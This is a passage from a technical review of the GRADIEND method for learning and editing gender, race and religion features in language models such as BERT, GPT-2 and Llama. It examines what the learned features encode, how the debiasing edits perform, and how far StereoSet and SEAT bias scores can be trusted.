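When the model confidently makes the correct prediction, there is little error to reduce, so the factual gradient is tiny. Take an encoder with b_e = 0 for which W_e·g_fact is 2 when p is 0.60. The feature value h is then tanh(2), or about 0.96. If p rises to 0.99 and g_diff stays the same, the input to tanh shrinks to a fortieth of its previous value and h falls to about 0.05. A sentence that is clearly about a woman would then get nearly the same value as one with no gender. The alternative gradient doesn't have this problem, because it grows as the model becomes more confident.

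The same issue could affect the original gender data, because the judge kept only templates on which BERT was right for every name. But BERT can be right without being certain, and most of the gender runs converged with the factual gradient as input.

aieng-lab's *Tutorial* on training describes a general version in which the encoder's input and the decoder's target can each be the factual gradient, the alternative gradient or their difference. The default is now the alternative gradient as input and the difference as target. For a confident model, the table implies that this input is nearly the target with its sign reversed. The encoder then has little to infer about the missing gradient, and GRADIEND becomes close to an ordinary autoencoder that compresses gradient differences into one number.

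## What the gradient-trained feature encodes

GRADIEND's training pushes the feature value h towards different values for the two classes, but it doesn't determine what h responds to in the gradient. To find out, Drechsel and Herbold tested the encoders of all seven models on three kinds of data:

- Held-out sentences like those in the training data, with "she" or "he" as the target word (or a race or religion word). The expected values are +1 and −1.
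- The same sentences with an unrelated word as the target, for instance "vision" in the sentence about Alice. The expected value is 0.
- Other sentences from BookCorpus, without first names or words for gender, race or religion. The expected value is again 0.

### Two correlations

They then calculated two correlations between h and the expected values, one using only the two trained classes and the other also including the neutral words. The table gives both, multiplied by 100. The race and religion columns are averages over the six features for each model, and the last column also covers examples from the class that each feature's training left out.

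| Model | Gender: two classes | Gender: with neutral words | Race and religion: two classes | Race and religion: with neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 95.7 | 71.3 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| BERT-large | 90.8 | 66.0 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| DistilBERT | 100.0 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 88.2 |
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 98.3 | 86.1 | 77.0 |
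| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 99.0 | 97.6 | 85.0 | 70.2 |

For gender, the mean score over the seven models is 97.8 for the two classes and 87.5 when neutral words are included. Every encoder separates "she" from "he" well, but the models differ much more on neutral words. Including them lowers BERT-base from 95.7 to 71.3 and GPT-2 only from 100.0 to 98.4.

A correlation near 100 on the two classes is a weaker result than it looks, because correlation ignores where the values lie and how far apart they are. The score would be 100 even if h were 0.3 for every female example and 0.1 for every male one. The neutral words help distinguish a scale from a two-way switch, because only a scale can place them in the middle.

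The size of the drop shows how far each encoder is from a pure switch. Suppose that half of the test examples are neutral and that the encoder gives exactly +1 to every female example and −1 to every male one. The correlation then depends only on where the neutral words land:

| Values of h for neutral words | Correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100 |
| All +1 | 82 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 71 |

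GPT-2, both Llama models and RoBERTa score far above the maximum a switch could reach under these assumptions. BERT-base and BERT-large don't, so their scores alone are not evidence that they have a scale. A different share of neutral examples would change the thresholds, but Drechsel and Herbold balanced the sizes of the test subsets. They write that neutral words mostly cluster around zero, though less precisely for some encoders.

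BERT's result may be weaker because a BERT model helped select the sentences, which could make BERT's factual gradients for the pronouns small. An encoder that amplifies small gradients enough to reach ±1 would also amplify the gradients of neutral words, which may be harder for the model to predict. RoBERTa doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it also uses the context on both sides of the hidden word yet scores 95.3.

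### What a value near zero means

Training never included neutral words, so Drechsel and Herbold conclude that the encoder learned a "polar" feature with two opposite ends, not just a binary one. The results for GPT-2 and Llama support this. However, h may be near zero either because a word lies midway between female and male or because it has nothing to do with gender.

The encoder's output h can be close to zero for a word even if the model doesn't represent that word as halfway between women and men. If the encoder's constant b_e is small, h is close to zero for any gradient at nearly right angles to the encoder's weight vector W_e. With 100 million or more weights, the gradient for a word like "vision" could easily be at such an angle.

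Intermediate cases would better test whether h behaves like a scale. Skyler is a girl's name 37% of the time in the name records Drechsel and Herbold used, so one could check whether h for Skyler falls between its values for Alice and Bob. Drechsel and Herbold leave open how well the method would handle attributes that vary continuously.

The neutral test also confirms that h describes a prediction rather than the whole text. Most encoders output a value close to zero when the target is "vision", even though the sentence is still about Alice.

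### How stable the values are

Drechsel and Herbold trained three gender encoders for each model and compared the values of h that each model's encoders gave to the same example. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean absolute difference was 0.004 for both Llama models, 0.006 for GPT-2 and 0.024 for RoBERTa. It was 0.117 for BERT-large, 0.179 for DistilBERT and 0.373 for BERT-base.

The figure for BERT-base is so high partly because one run failed. With neutral words included, that run's correlation was 7.6, compared with 71.3 and 70.6 for the other two. For DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the final version was the run with the lowest of the three correlations on this measure, which could happen because selection was based only on the two trained classes. Choosing the best of three runs therefore did not inflate these two models' results on neutral words.

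Stable values show that training reliably finds the same feature in GPT-2 and Llama, but an encoder that had learned something narrower than gender could be equally stable.

### Weaker separation in Llama

The Llama encoders separate races and religions less well than the others do. On the two trained classes, the five smaller models score between 95.6 and 99.7 for every pair, while the Llama models score between 71.4 and 90.3. Drechsel and Herbold attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits many of the words for races and religions.

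GPT-2 also sees only the text to the left, yet it scores high, so that restriction alone is unlikely to explain Llama's weaker results. The tokenizer could matter in more than one way. Drechsel and Herbold removed multi-token targets from the training data, so the Llama encoders may have learned from fewer different words, which could hurt them even if no fragments remained. Llama is also much larger than the other models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and tokenization.

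The Llama models also lower the average for Christian/Muslim, which at 92.2 is the lowest of the three religion pairs. In the five smaller models, the pair averages 99.1 on the trained classes, slightly higher than the other two. Drechsel and Herbold consider Christian/Muslim the hardest distinction because texts about the two religions overlap more in wording and meaning, but it is harder only in the Llama models or when the score includes neutral words and the third religion.

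### Races and religions outside the training pair

Each race or religion feature is trained on two classes, so examples from the third show how the encoder treats a class it wasn't trained on. The Black/White features often separate White from non-White examples, with Asian examples towards the Black end. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that the language models' training data may have been dominated by White people. The religion features encode Judaism and Islam as closer to each other than to Christianity.

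Such a pattern could reveal a grouping that nobody put into the word lists. But because h is a single number, the third class must fall somewhere on the scale, and it may fall near one end for reasons unrelated to religion or race. Word frequency is one possible reason. The Wikipedia data contain four to five times as many sentences with Christian words as with Jewish or Muslim ones, so an encoder that separated common words from rare ones would also put Judaism and Islam together.

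Frequency is less likely to explain the results for race, because there are almost as many sentences with Black words as with White words. The geographical words in the lists may be responsible instead. The results show that the model's gradients for certain words resemble each other in Wikipedia sentences. They don't show that the model makes similar predictions about Asian and Black people, let alone that it treats them worse than White people.

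In their later paper on the GRADIEND software, Drechsel and Herbold extended the comparison to a multilingual version of BERT, using a method they call cross-encoding. To find out how the class "Muslim" relates to the class "Asian", for example, it works as follows:

1. Take every feature trained with Muslim as one of its two classes.
2. Reverse the signs where necessary, so that Muslim is always positive.
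3. Run the Asian examples through each of these encoders and average the values of h.

Muslim was positively associated with Asian and Black and negatively with White, while Christian and Jewish were more closely aligned with White. Muslim was also the only religion with a clearly negative association on a separate sentiment feature. The grouping of Christian with Jewish differs from the earlier result, in which Judaism was closer to Islam than to Christianity. The two results come from different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to any fixed ordering of the religions.

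The cross-encoding values are averages over three training runs, which gave mostly similar results. However, the study has no null controls, so Drechsel and Herbold treat the associations as hypotheses. A suitable control would be to train features on arbitrary groups of words with similar frequencies and measure how strongly those features appear associated with Muslim or Asian examples.

### Gender or just the word "she"?

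The main rival explanation for the gender results is that h encodes only which word is the target. The researcher has to supply "she" as the correct answer to compute the factual gradient for Alice's sentence. An encoder that detected whether the target was "she" or "he" would separate the classes perfectly without any broader representation of gender. It would also give values near zero for "vision", so the neutral test doesn't rule out this explanation.

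Drechsel and Herbold leave out the weights of the prediction head, but that doesn't hide the target. The head has an output vector u_v for each word v, and the model's probability for the word is p_v. Apart from rescaling steps, the gradient of the error with respect to the final activation is

Σ p_v u_v − u_target.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "she", with output vector (1, 0) and probability 0.6, and "he", with output vector (0, 1) and probability 0.4.

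| Target | Gradient passed back to the layers |
|---|---|
| she | (0.6, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.4) |
| he | (0.6, 0.4) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.6) |

The signs alone identify the target, and the gradients of all the earlier weights are calculated from this vector. Real gradients lose much of their length in this step, 95% to 99% according to *grad bottleneck 2B*, which describes a set of models built to study this loss. But the encoder only has to distinguish two words, so even the small remainder may be enough.

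The target can also affect the gradients through the matrix that some models share between the embeddings and the output step, since leaving out the head may not exclude this matrix. NVIDIA's *LLM Pre-Training with NeMo Automodel* describes a GPT-2 implementation that shares it. In the example, the row for "she" would get a gradient of −0.4 times the final activation if the target is "she" and +0.6 times the final activation if it is "he". Leaving out the embeddings would remove this effect, but the target would still affect the gradients of every other layer.

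The sign of h probably follows the target word rather than the name. When the model divides all its probability between the two pronouns, the factual and alternative gradients point in opposite directions. If b_e is also close to zero, an encoder that gives "she" after Alice a positive value must give "he" after Alice a negative one, as it does for "he" after Bob.

This rules out the interpretation that h encodes whether Alice is a woman's name, but h could still encode either the pronoun "she" alone or female words in general.

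### Unseen word pairs

Drechsel and Herbold tested the gender encoders on words that were never targets in training. They took 1,000 English Wikipedia texts for each word in five pairs: she/he, woman/man, girl/boy, mother/father and daughter/son. The texts average about 400 words, compared with 17 in the training data. They contain headings and line breaks, and had not been filtered to remove other gendered words.

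The pair she/he transferred well in all seven models, so the feature doesn't depend on short sentences from novels. The results for the other four pairs varied:

- **BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT** also separated the unseen pairs, although more examples landed near zero than for she/he.
- **RoBERTa** seemed to have learned a narrow feature for she/he.
- **GPT-2 and Llama** gave female words higher values than male ones, but the values were mostly small.
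- **The instruction-tuned Llama** also separated female from male words, with all the values shifted towards the male end.

The word-identity explanation thus seems right for RoBERTa and at least incomplete for the others. We would not expect an encoder that detected only "she" and "he" to give "mother" a higher value than "father".

Drechsel and Herbold point out that few words fit where "he" or "she" is missing, while "woman" competes with "girl", "person" and others, which could explain the weaker separation. For GPT-2 and Llama, they also attribute it to the missing right-hand context. aieng-lab's guide *decoder only* also warns that gradients can be weak or unstable when the left-hand context provides too little information. Neither explanation accounts for the contrast between RoBERTa and BERT, since both use the full context and face the same choice of words.

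The models that generalise best have the lowest correlations on neutral words. RoBERTa and GPT-2 score 95.3 and 98.4 on these words but generalise less well than BERT-base, which scores 71.3. A narrow detector for two pronouns would score high because it would not respond to other words. A broader gender feature might also respond to ordinary words with gendered associations, which are labelled neutral in the test, and so score lower. This is speculative with only seven models, but it is a reason not to choose an encoder by these correlations alone.

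Even if the encoder succeeds on the unseen pairs, it may only have learned a component shared by the output vectors for "she", "woman" and "mother", much like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word2vec vectors. The target's output vector enters the gradient directly, so an encoder that had learned this component from "she" would also give "mother" a positive value. The component would be a real gender feature of the model's vocabulary, but it wouldn't explain how the model uses "Alice" to predict "she".

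Cross-encoding in multilingual BERT adds slight evidence that the feature transfers between languages. In some cases, the feature for "he" and "she" was associated with masculine and feminine German articles. Like the race and religion results, this finding lacks controls, and grammatical gender isn't the same as a person's gender.

### Sentiment words held out of training

The software paper contains a stricter test of whether the method can learn more than individual words, though for sentiment, not gender. Drechsel and Herbold hid adjectives in tweets, using the ten most frequent positive and ten most frequent negative ones from a published list. They divided the data by word, with 60% of the words for training and 20% each for validation and testing, so no adjective was a target in both training and testing.

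BERT-base's encoder clearly separated the training words and, less strongly, the held-out words. "Late", "sick" and "tired" got less negative values than the other negative words in their group, perhaps because the model associates them less strongly with negative sentiment. The held-out result is tentative because only a few words were held out, but memorising the training words can't explain it.

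The sentiment encoder had the advantage of training on about six different words per class, whereas the gender encoders had only "she" as the female target and "he" as the male one. A gender encoder could therefore solve its task completely by learning those two pronouns. Drechsel and Herbold suggest training on several pairs at once, such as she/he and woman/man, to get a more general feature. One could then hold out mother/father and repeat the sentiment test for gender.

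### Whether h can measure a stereotype

Even a general gender feature would have to be linked to bias. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 after a sentence about a nurse and 0.2 after one about an engineer, and "he" has the remaining probability in each case. The factual gradients for "she" are then 0.1 and 0.8 times g_diff. If W_e·g_diff is 3 in both sentences and b_e is zero, h is tanh(0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.29 for the nurse and tanh(0.8 × 3) ≈ 0.98 for the engineer. The stereotypical case gets the lower value because the model already gave "she" a high probability, which makes the gradient small.

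Reading h as a measure of how female a context is would therefore get the stereotype backwards. With the alternative gradient as input, the order reverses, but in this simplified case h still reflects only how improbable the target is under the model, which can be read from the output probabilities without an encoder. Real sentences also differ in g_diff, so h may carry further information about them. Testing this would require comparing sentences about nurses and engineers in which the model gives "she" the same probability.

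## What happens when the feature is used to rewrite the model

GRADIEND's decoder allows a more direct test than its encoder because a researcher can add the decoder's output to the model's weights and measure how the predictions change.

### Choosing among 240 edits

The edited weights are

W̃ = W + α·dec(h), where dec(h) = h·W_d + b_d.

W is the original weights, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The researcher now chooses h instead of taking it from the encoder, so h can lie outside the range from −1 to 1. For each model, Drechsel and Herbold tried every combination of 15 values of h and 16 of α, and kept whichever of the 240 edited versions had the highest balanced score.

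For gender, they calculated this score from 500 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies." The model has to supply a first name. P_t(F) is the total probability it gives to women's names in sentence t, and P_t(M) is the total for men's names. Names that both use, such as Skyler, count partly towards each. With n sentences,

balanced score = L × (1/n) Σ (1 − |P_t(F) − P_t(M)|) × (P_t(F) + P_t(M)).

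L measures language ability on neutral sentences. For masked models it is the share of hidden tokens that the model predicts correctly. For causal models it is 1/(1 + perplexity), where perplexity is 1 for perfect next-word prediction and grows as predictions get worse. This factor prevents the search from choosing an edit that removes bias by ruining the model. The other two factors work as follows:

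| Women's names | Men's names | Balance | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The balance factor penalises a preference for either gender. The total excludes the trivial solution in the last row, where the model treats the genders equally because it hardly predicts names.

The formula applies the balance factor to each sentence before averaging. A model that supplies women's names in sentences about babies and men's names in sentences about video games therefore scores badly, even if the two genders are equal overall. This step also introduces stereotypes into the method, since the search finds the edit that works best on stereotyped sentences.

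### What the winning edits changed

The table shows the setting chosen for each model, with the average probabilities and the balanced score before and after the edit.

| Model | h | α | Women's names | Men's names | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.322 → 0.363 |
| BERT-large | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.280 → 0.397 |
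| DistilBERT | −1 | 0.0005 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.230 → 0.231 |
| RoBERTa | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.208 → 0.354 |
| GPT-2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.012 → 0.031 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.022 → 0.027 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.59 | 0.021 → 0.035 |

BERT-large and RoBERTa improved the most, and DistilBERT hardly changed. But a higher score doesn't always mean less bias. GPT-2's score rose by a factor of 2.6, nearly all of it because the model predicted names more often, with their total probability rising from 0.117 to 0.302.

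In the instruction-tuned Llama, women's and men's names were equally likely on average before the edit, but afterwards men's names were four times as likely. The score still rose because it measures the gap within each sentence. If the total probability of names is about the same in every sentence, the published figures imply that the average gap fell from about 0.64 to 0.45. The original gaps must have favoured women's names in some sentences and men's in others, since they cancelled out. The new gaps must nearly all favour men's names, because the overall difference of 0.44 is almost as large as the average gap. The edit seems to have replaced stereotypes that varied by sentence with a general bias towards men's names.

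### Why the grid is nearly symmetric

When Drechsel and Herbold plotted the results for all values of h and α, reversing both signs made little difference. The reason is that α·h·W_d stays the same when both signs flip and only α·b_d changes sign, so the two updates differ by 2α·b_d. With the vectors from the earlier toy model, W_d = (2, 0, 0) and b_d = (1, 1, 0), the updates are:

| h | α | Change in the weights |
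|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1, 0) |
| −1 | −0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| 10 | 0.1 | (2.1, 0.1, 0) |
| −10 | −0.1 | (1.9, −0.1, 0) |

Both pairs differ by (0.2, 0.2, 0), but this difference matters much less when h is 10. The model shifts towards men when h and α have the same sign and towards women when their signs differ. This symmetry doesn't hold when h is close to zero or α is large.

At moderate values, these shifts reduce language ability only slightly. Drechsel and Herbold also searched for the most female-biased and most male-biased versions of each model. The female-biased BERT-base gives women's names a probability of 0.95, up from 0.41, while its accuracy on neutral text falls only from 49.6% to 49.0%. Larger steps damage the model. By default, the group's later software uses the largest learning rate that keeps language ability at or above a set minimum, which gives the strongest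 shift towards a chosen class instead of a balance between two.

Biasing a model was easier than debiasing it. One likely reason is that W_d mainly produces the same shift in every sentence. Biasing requires this kind of shift, but debiasing requires shifts in opposite directions, with more men's names in the sentence about babies and more women's names in the one about video games.

When h = 0, only b_d remains, the part of the decoder that mainly weakens the link between name and pronoun. This setting worked best for BERT-base, and similar settings did better than the unedited model in most other cases but were never the best. However, b_d can also shift the model towards one gender. Subtracting a small multiple of it from DistilBERT's weights raised the probability of men's names from 0.36 to 0.60 and cut that of women's names from 0.31 to 0.04.

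### Does the edit carry over to other words?

The masked models also completed texts of the form "Is Alice a 'woman' or a 'man'? Alice is a ___", with the two nouns in either order. The edited BERT models gave "woman" and "man" similar probabilities on average, and whether the names had appeared in GRADIEND's training data made little difference. In RoBERTa, the edit balanced the answers for one order of the nouns and overcorrected for the other.

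This indicates that the edit affects more than "he" and "she". However, averages over many names can't show whether the model still associates Alice with women. A model that always matched names to their usual gender and one that chose at random would both have balanced averages on a list with equal numbers of women's and men's names. Limisiewicz and colleagues' edit showed that weakening a stereotype can also weaken factual gender information, and the GRADIEND experiments don't measure the two separately.

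### StereoSet and SEAT

Drechsel and Herbold used two established bias tests to compare GRADIEND with other methods. Researchers still use both, for example in *RobustDebias* (2026), a study of debiasing during fine-tuning.

StereoSet tests a model on sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", each with three possible words for the blank: a stereotypical one ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). The stereotype score is how often the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal is 50%. A separate language score is how often it gives a meaningful word a higher probability than the meaningless one.

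The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) examines a model's activations instead of its predictions. Liang and colleagues used a similar test to evaluate SentDebias. SEAT compares activations by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and gives an effect size that should ideally be zero. The gender score is the average absolute effect size across six such tests.

The two tests often disagree about which method is best, so Drechsel and Herbold combined their results by rank. For each model and test, they ranked all the methods and rescaled the ranks so that 1 is the best and 0 the worst. They averaged these scores over the models and the two tests. This prevents one model from dominating the result, but it hides the size of the differences, so a method can rank well by being only slightly better than many others.

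### Results for gender

The comparison covered 16 debiasing variants and the unedited models. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on text with gendered words swapped. The dropout method trains it further with more of the network randomly switched off. INLP removes gender information that linear classifiers can detect in the activations, and SentDebias subtracts a gender subspace from sentence vectors.

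| Method | Mean rank | StereoSet | SEAT | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND + INLP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | All seven |
| CDA + INLP | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | No Llama |
| Dropout + INLP | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | No Llama |
| INLP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | All seven |
| GRADIEND + SentDebias | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | All seven |
| SentDebias | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | All seven |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | All seven |
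| CDA | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | No Llama |
| GRADIEND, female-biased | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | All seven |
| GRADIEND, male-biased | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | All seven |
| Dropout | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No Llama |
| Unedited model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | All seven |

Drechsel and Herbold did not test any variant with CDA or Dropout on the two Llama models because the extra training would have taken too much compute. In their conference slides, they call GRADIEND the strongest weight-changing approach for gender. It would be fairer to call GRADIEND and CDA tied, since GRADIEND leads by 0.02, and CDA was tested on fewer models and did slightly better on SEAT.

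The combination with INLP has a much clearer lead, but INLP trains classifiers on examples labelled by gender, so the best result in the comparison depends partly on labelled probes. INLP and SentDebias also change activations while the model runs, and users have to add that step to their software. GRADIEND, CDA and Dropout produce models that run without any extra step.

Individual results are less impressive than the ranks. GRADIEND lowered BERT-large's stereotype score from 61.3% to 55.7%, a clear improvement. BERT-base's score fell only from 61.2% to 60.5%, a change smaller than the margin of error of about 1.9 points on each figure. GPT-2's stereotype score improved from 62.7% to 59.1%, but its SEAT score worsened from 0.11 to 0.15. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that, given the margins of error, existing debiasing methods look less effective than earlier research suggested.

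GRADIEND reduced the models' language ability only slightly. It lowered StereoSet's language score by 0.7 percentage points on average. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, didn't change, and the average on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, fell by 0.6 points. Adding INLP increased the drop in the SuperGLUE average to 1.7 points.

### Results for race and religion

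GRADIEND worked less well for race and religion. The last column gives the average change in StereoSet's language score, in percentage points.

| GRADIEND variant | Mean rank | StereoSet | SEAT | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian/White | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.36 | −5.5 |
| Asian/Black | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.25 | −8.1 |
| Black/White | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.1 |
| Unedited model, race | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.64 | |
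| Christian/Jewish | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.4 |
| Christian/Muslim | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.27 | −2.7 |
| Jewish/Muslim | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.25 | −0.8 |
| Unedited model, religion | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 | |

All six variants rank above the unedited model on StereoSet, but five of them rank below it on SEAT. No method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT. The two variants with the best StereoSet ranks for race also damaged language ability the most. However, a few individual models improved significantly without a significant loss of language ability, such as GPT-2 with the Asian/Black edit and RoBERTa with the Christian/Muslim edit. Drechsel and Herbold found no other weight-changing method that achieved this.

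They attribute the weaker averages to the less carefully controlled training data. They also point out that each edit targets only two of the three classes and so could not be expected to remove all the bias.

The search itself may be another cause. It used stereotyped sentences for gender, but for race and religion it used held-out Wikipedia sentences like those in the training data. Making "Synagogue" as likely as "Church" after "Cathedrals of the Roman Catholic" would raise the balance factor but make the model's predictions less accurate. The average probabilities of these words are also low, at most about 2%. In a sentence where one class has a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.0002, the balance factor is 0.98, although the first is a hundred times as likely. The search then mainly favours edits that make such words more likely.

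It is unclear how far the edits moved these probabilities, because the paper's table for race and religion lists identical values before and after the edit for every model. This is presumably a reporting error.

### How far to trust the bias scores

The versions of GRADIEND that make models more biased also rank above the unedited models, at 0.36 and 0.32 compared with 0.17. On StereoSet, the female-biased version ranks slightly above the debiased one. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that every approach made the models less biased "according to the utilized debiasing metrics". The results for the female-biased BERT-base give reason to doubt those metrics. It gives women's names a probability of 0.95 in stereotyped sentences, yet its stereotype score of 59.0% is closer to the ideal than the debiased version's 60.5%.

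Some of this may be harmless. Most of the unedited models lean male, so an edit that pushes them towards women could cancel part of the bias. The "male-biased" GPT-2 is also more balanced than the original, with probabilities of 0.12 for women's names and 0.13 for men's, compared with 0.03 and 0.09 in the original. But a stereotype score can also approach 50% because an edit disturbs the model's preferences in general, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a targeted improvement.

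An experiment with fine-tuning strengthens that suspicion. Drechsel and Herbold trained five models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a task about what pronouns refer to, with no step intended to reduce bias. BERT-base's stereotype score fell from 61.2% to 48.6%, and RoBERTa's from 66.8% to 50.3%. GRADIEND alone reduced them only to 60.5% and 63.9%. The models don't seem to have learned the task. Most of the accuracies are 63.46% and a few are 36.54%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every question. Training that apparently taught the models little or nothing moved these stereotype scores closer to the ideal than GRADIEND, which was designed to reduce bias.

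Critics had raised other problems with StereoSet before GRADIEND appeared. The best-known critique is by Blodgett and colleagues (2021). *BanStereoSet* (2024), which adapts the test to Bangla, counts the sentences affected by five of their objections: 58 paired unrelated groups and attributes, 47 contained no meaningful or harmful stereotype, 35 were awkwardly written, 15 had options that didn't form a stereotype and its opposite, and 9 applied a stereotype to the wrong group. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) adds an example about Ethiopia where it is unclear what racial bias the item captures. Drechsel and Herbold cite Blodgett and colleagues as their reason for leaving out a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, but keep StereoSet, which the same critique covers.

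According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023), the scoring method itself is also invalid, so better sentences would not be enough. The method has no control group, so if a model gives "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" in a sentence about women, nobody checks whether it does the same for men. The method also ignores how common the words are. A model might rank "soft" above "determined" because "soft" is more likely in any sentence.

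Defenders of StereoSet emphasise its third option, a meaningless word. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) chose the test because this option makes it possible to separate language ability from stereotyping, which a test with only two options can't do. This helps detect a badly damaged model, but it doesn't answer the objections about control groups and word frequency. The same study warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. The GRADIEND comparison could not detect this because it scores each edit only on the attribute it targets.

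Bias tests may disagree because each measures a real but narrow part of gender stereotyping. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs correlated only weakly even after their gender items were cleaned by hand. StereoSet concentrates on psychological traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour, and the two agreed much better when their content was balanced. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) mentions a further difficulty, that annotators may regard a stereotype such as Asians being good at maths as neutral or even positive.

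SEAT's main weakness in this comparison is imprecision. BERT-base's gender score before editing is 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.29. SEAT also doesn't measure which words a model will predict. The balanced score, which measures predicted names sentence by sentence, is closer to this report's definition of bias than either test, but Drechsel and Herbold also used it to choose the edits.

### From an edit to a location

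aieng-lab advertises its software as a way to "find where a language model encodes a feature". Suppose the bias scores were perfect and the edit removed the bias completely. Would that show where the bias had been?

Removing a bias by editing certain weights does not show that those weights produced it, because a change in one place can offset an effect produced in another. In an invented example, a model's preference for "she" after "the nurse" is (w_1 + w_2)·x, with x = 1, w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 0, so the whole preference comes from w_1. Setting w_2 to −2 cancels the preference and leaves w_1 unchanged. The gradient can't identify the source either, since the preference changes at the same rate, x, for both weights. A method that follows the gradient would subtract 1 from each, ending with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, which puts half of the correction in a weight that contributed nothing to the bias.

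Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that this problem is serious in a real model. They repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention modules):

1. They used labelled probes to find the 16 heads from which truthfulness was easiest to read.
2. They steered those heads along the difference-in-means direction for true and false answers. This worked much better than the same procedure on 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm the location.
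3. They then optimised the edit for each set of heads by training it to favour truthful answers. The random heads now often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model.
4. They tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were as effective as the best edits, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

The selected heads' apparent advantage came largely from how the researchers had constructed the edit. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a concept is located in the model. They tested one concept in one model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which resemble StereoSet more than free text does. Still, their experiment shows that even a comparison with random locations can mislead if the edits are not equally well optimised.

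*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists three questions that a successful edit leaves open: whether editing works better where the evidence of location is stronger, whether the edited component is necessary for the effect, and whether editing another component would have worked better. The GRADIEND experiments don't answer any of these. They also start with less evidence of location than the truthfulness study, because the edit can change nearly every weight in every layer outside the prediction head. The edit shows that moving the weights in a particular direction is enough to change predictions, but it doesn't isolate any part of the model.

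StereoSet can't fill this gap because, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out, it measures a preference without locating its source. A better test would train one version of GRADIEND on selected weights and another on an equally large random set of weights, and optimise both equally well. The later software can already restrict GRADIEND to the most important 10% of weights, but Drechsel and Herbold didn't compare the result with a random 10%.

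No one seems to have independently replicated the rewriting results. The software paper reproduces the gender, race and religion features in multilingual BERT, but Drechsel and Herbold wrote that paper too, and it doesn't repeat the comparison with other debiasing methods. They have published the edited gender models for all seven base models, so another group could test them without training GRADIEND again. That group could start by checking how often the edited models still predict "she" for Alice.

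## What learned features share in the model's weights

Researchers can also use GRADIEND's decoder to compare features of the same model, without editing it. The decoder vector W_d has one entry for every weight, so it shows whether two features involve the same weights. If "she"/"he" and "woman"/"man" shared most of their important weights, this would suggest that the model has a general mechanism for gender, whereas if they shared few, each feature might concern little more than its own two words. The most detailed comparison covers the German words for "the".

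### Counting shared weights

Top-k overlap takes three steps:

1. Rank the model's weights by the size of their entries in W_d, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Keep the k highest-ranked weights for each feature. The studies below use k = 1,000.
3. Count the weights that are on both lists and divide by k.

In this invented example, the model has six weights and k is 3.

| Weight | Entry for feature A | Entry for feature B |
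|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.3 |

The top three weights are 1, 2 and 3 for feature A and 1, 3 and 4 for feature B. Weights 1 and 3 are on both lists, so the overlap is two out of three, or 67%. Weight 1 counts as shared even though its entries have opposite signs, because the overlap measures which weights the two features affect most, not whether they push those weights in the same direction.

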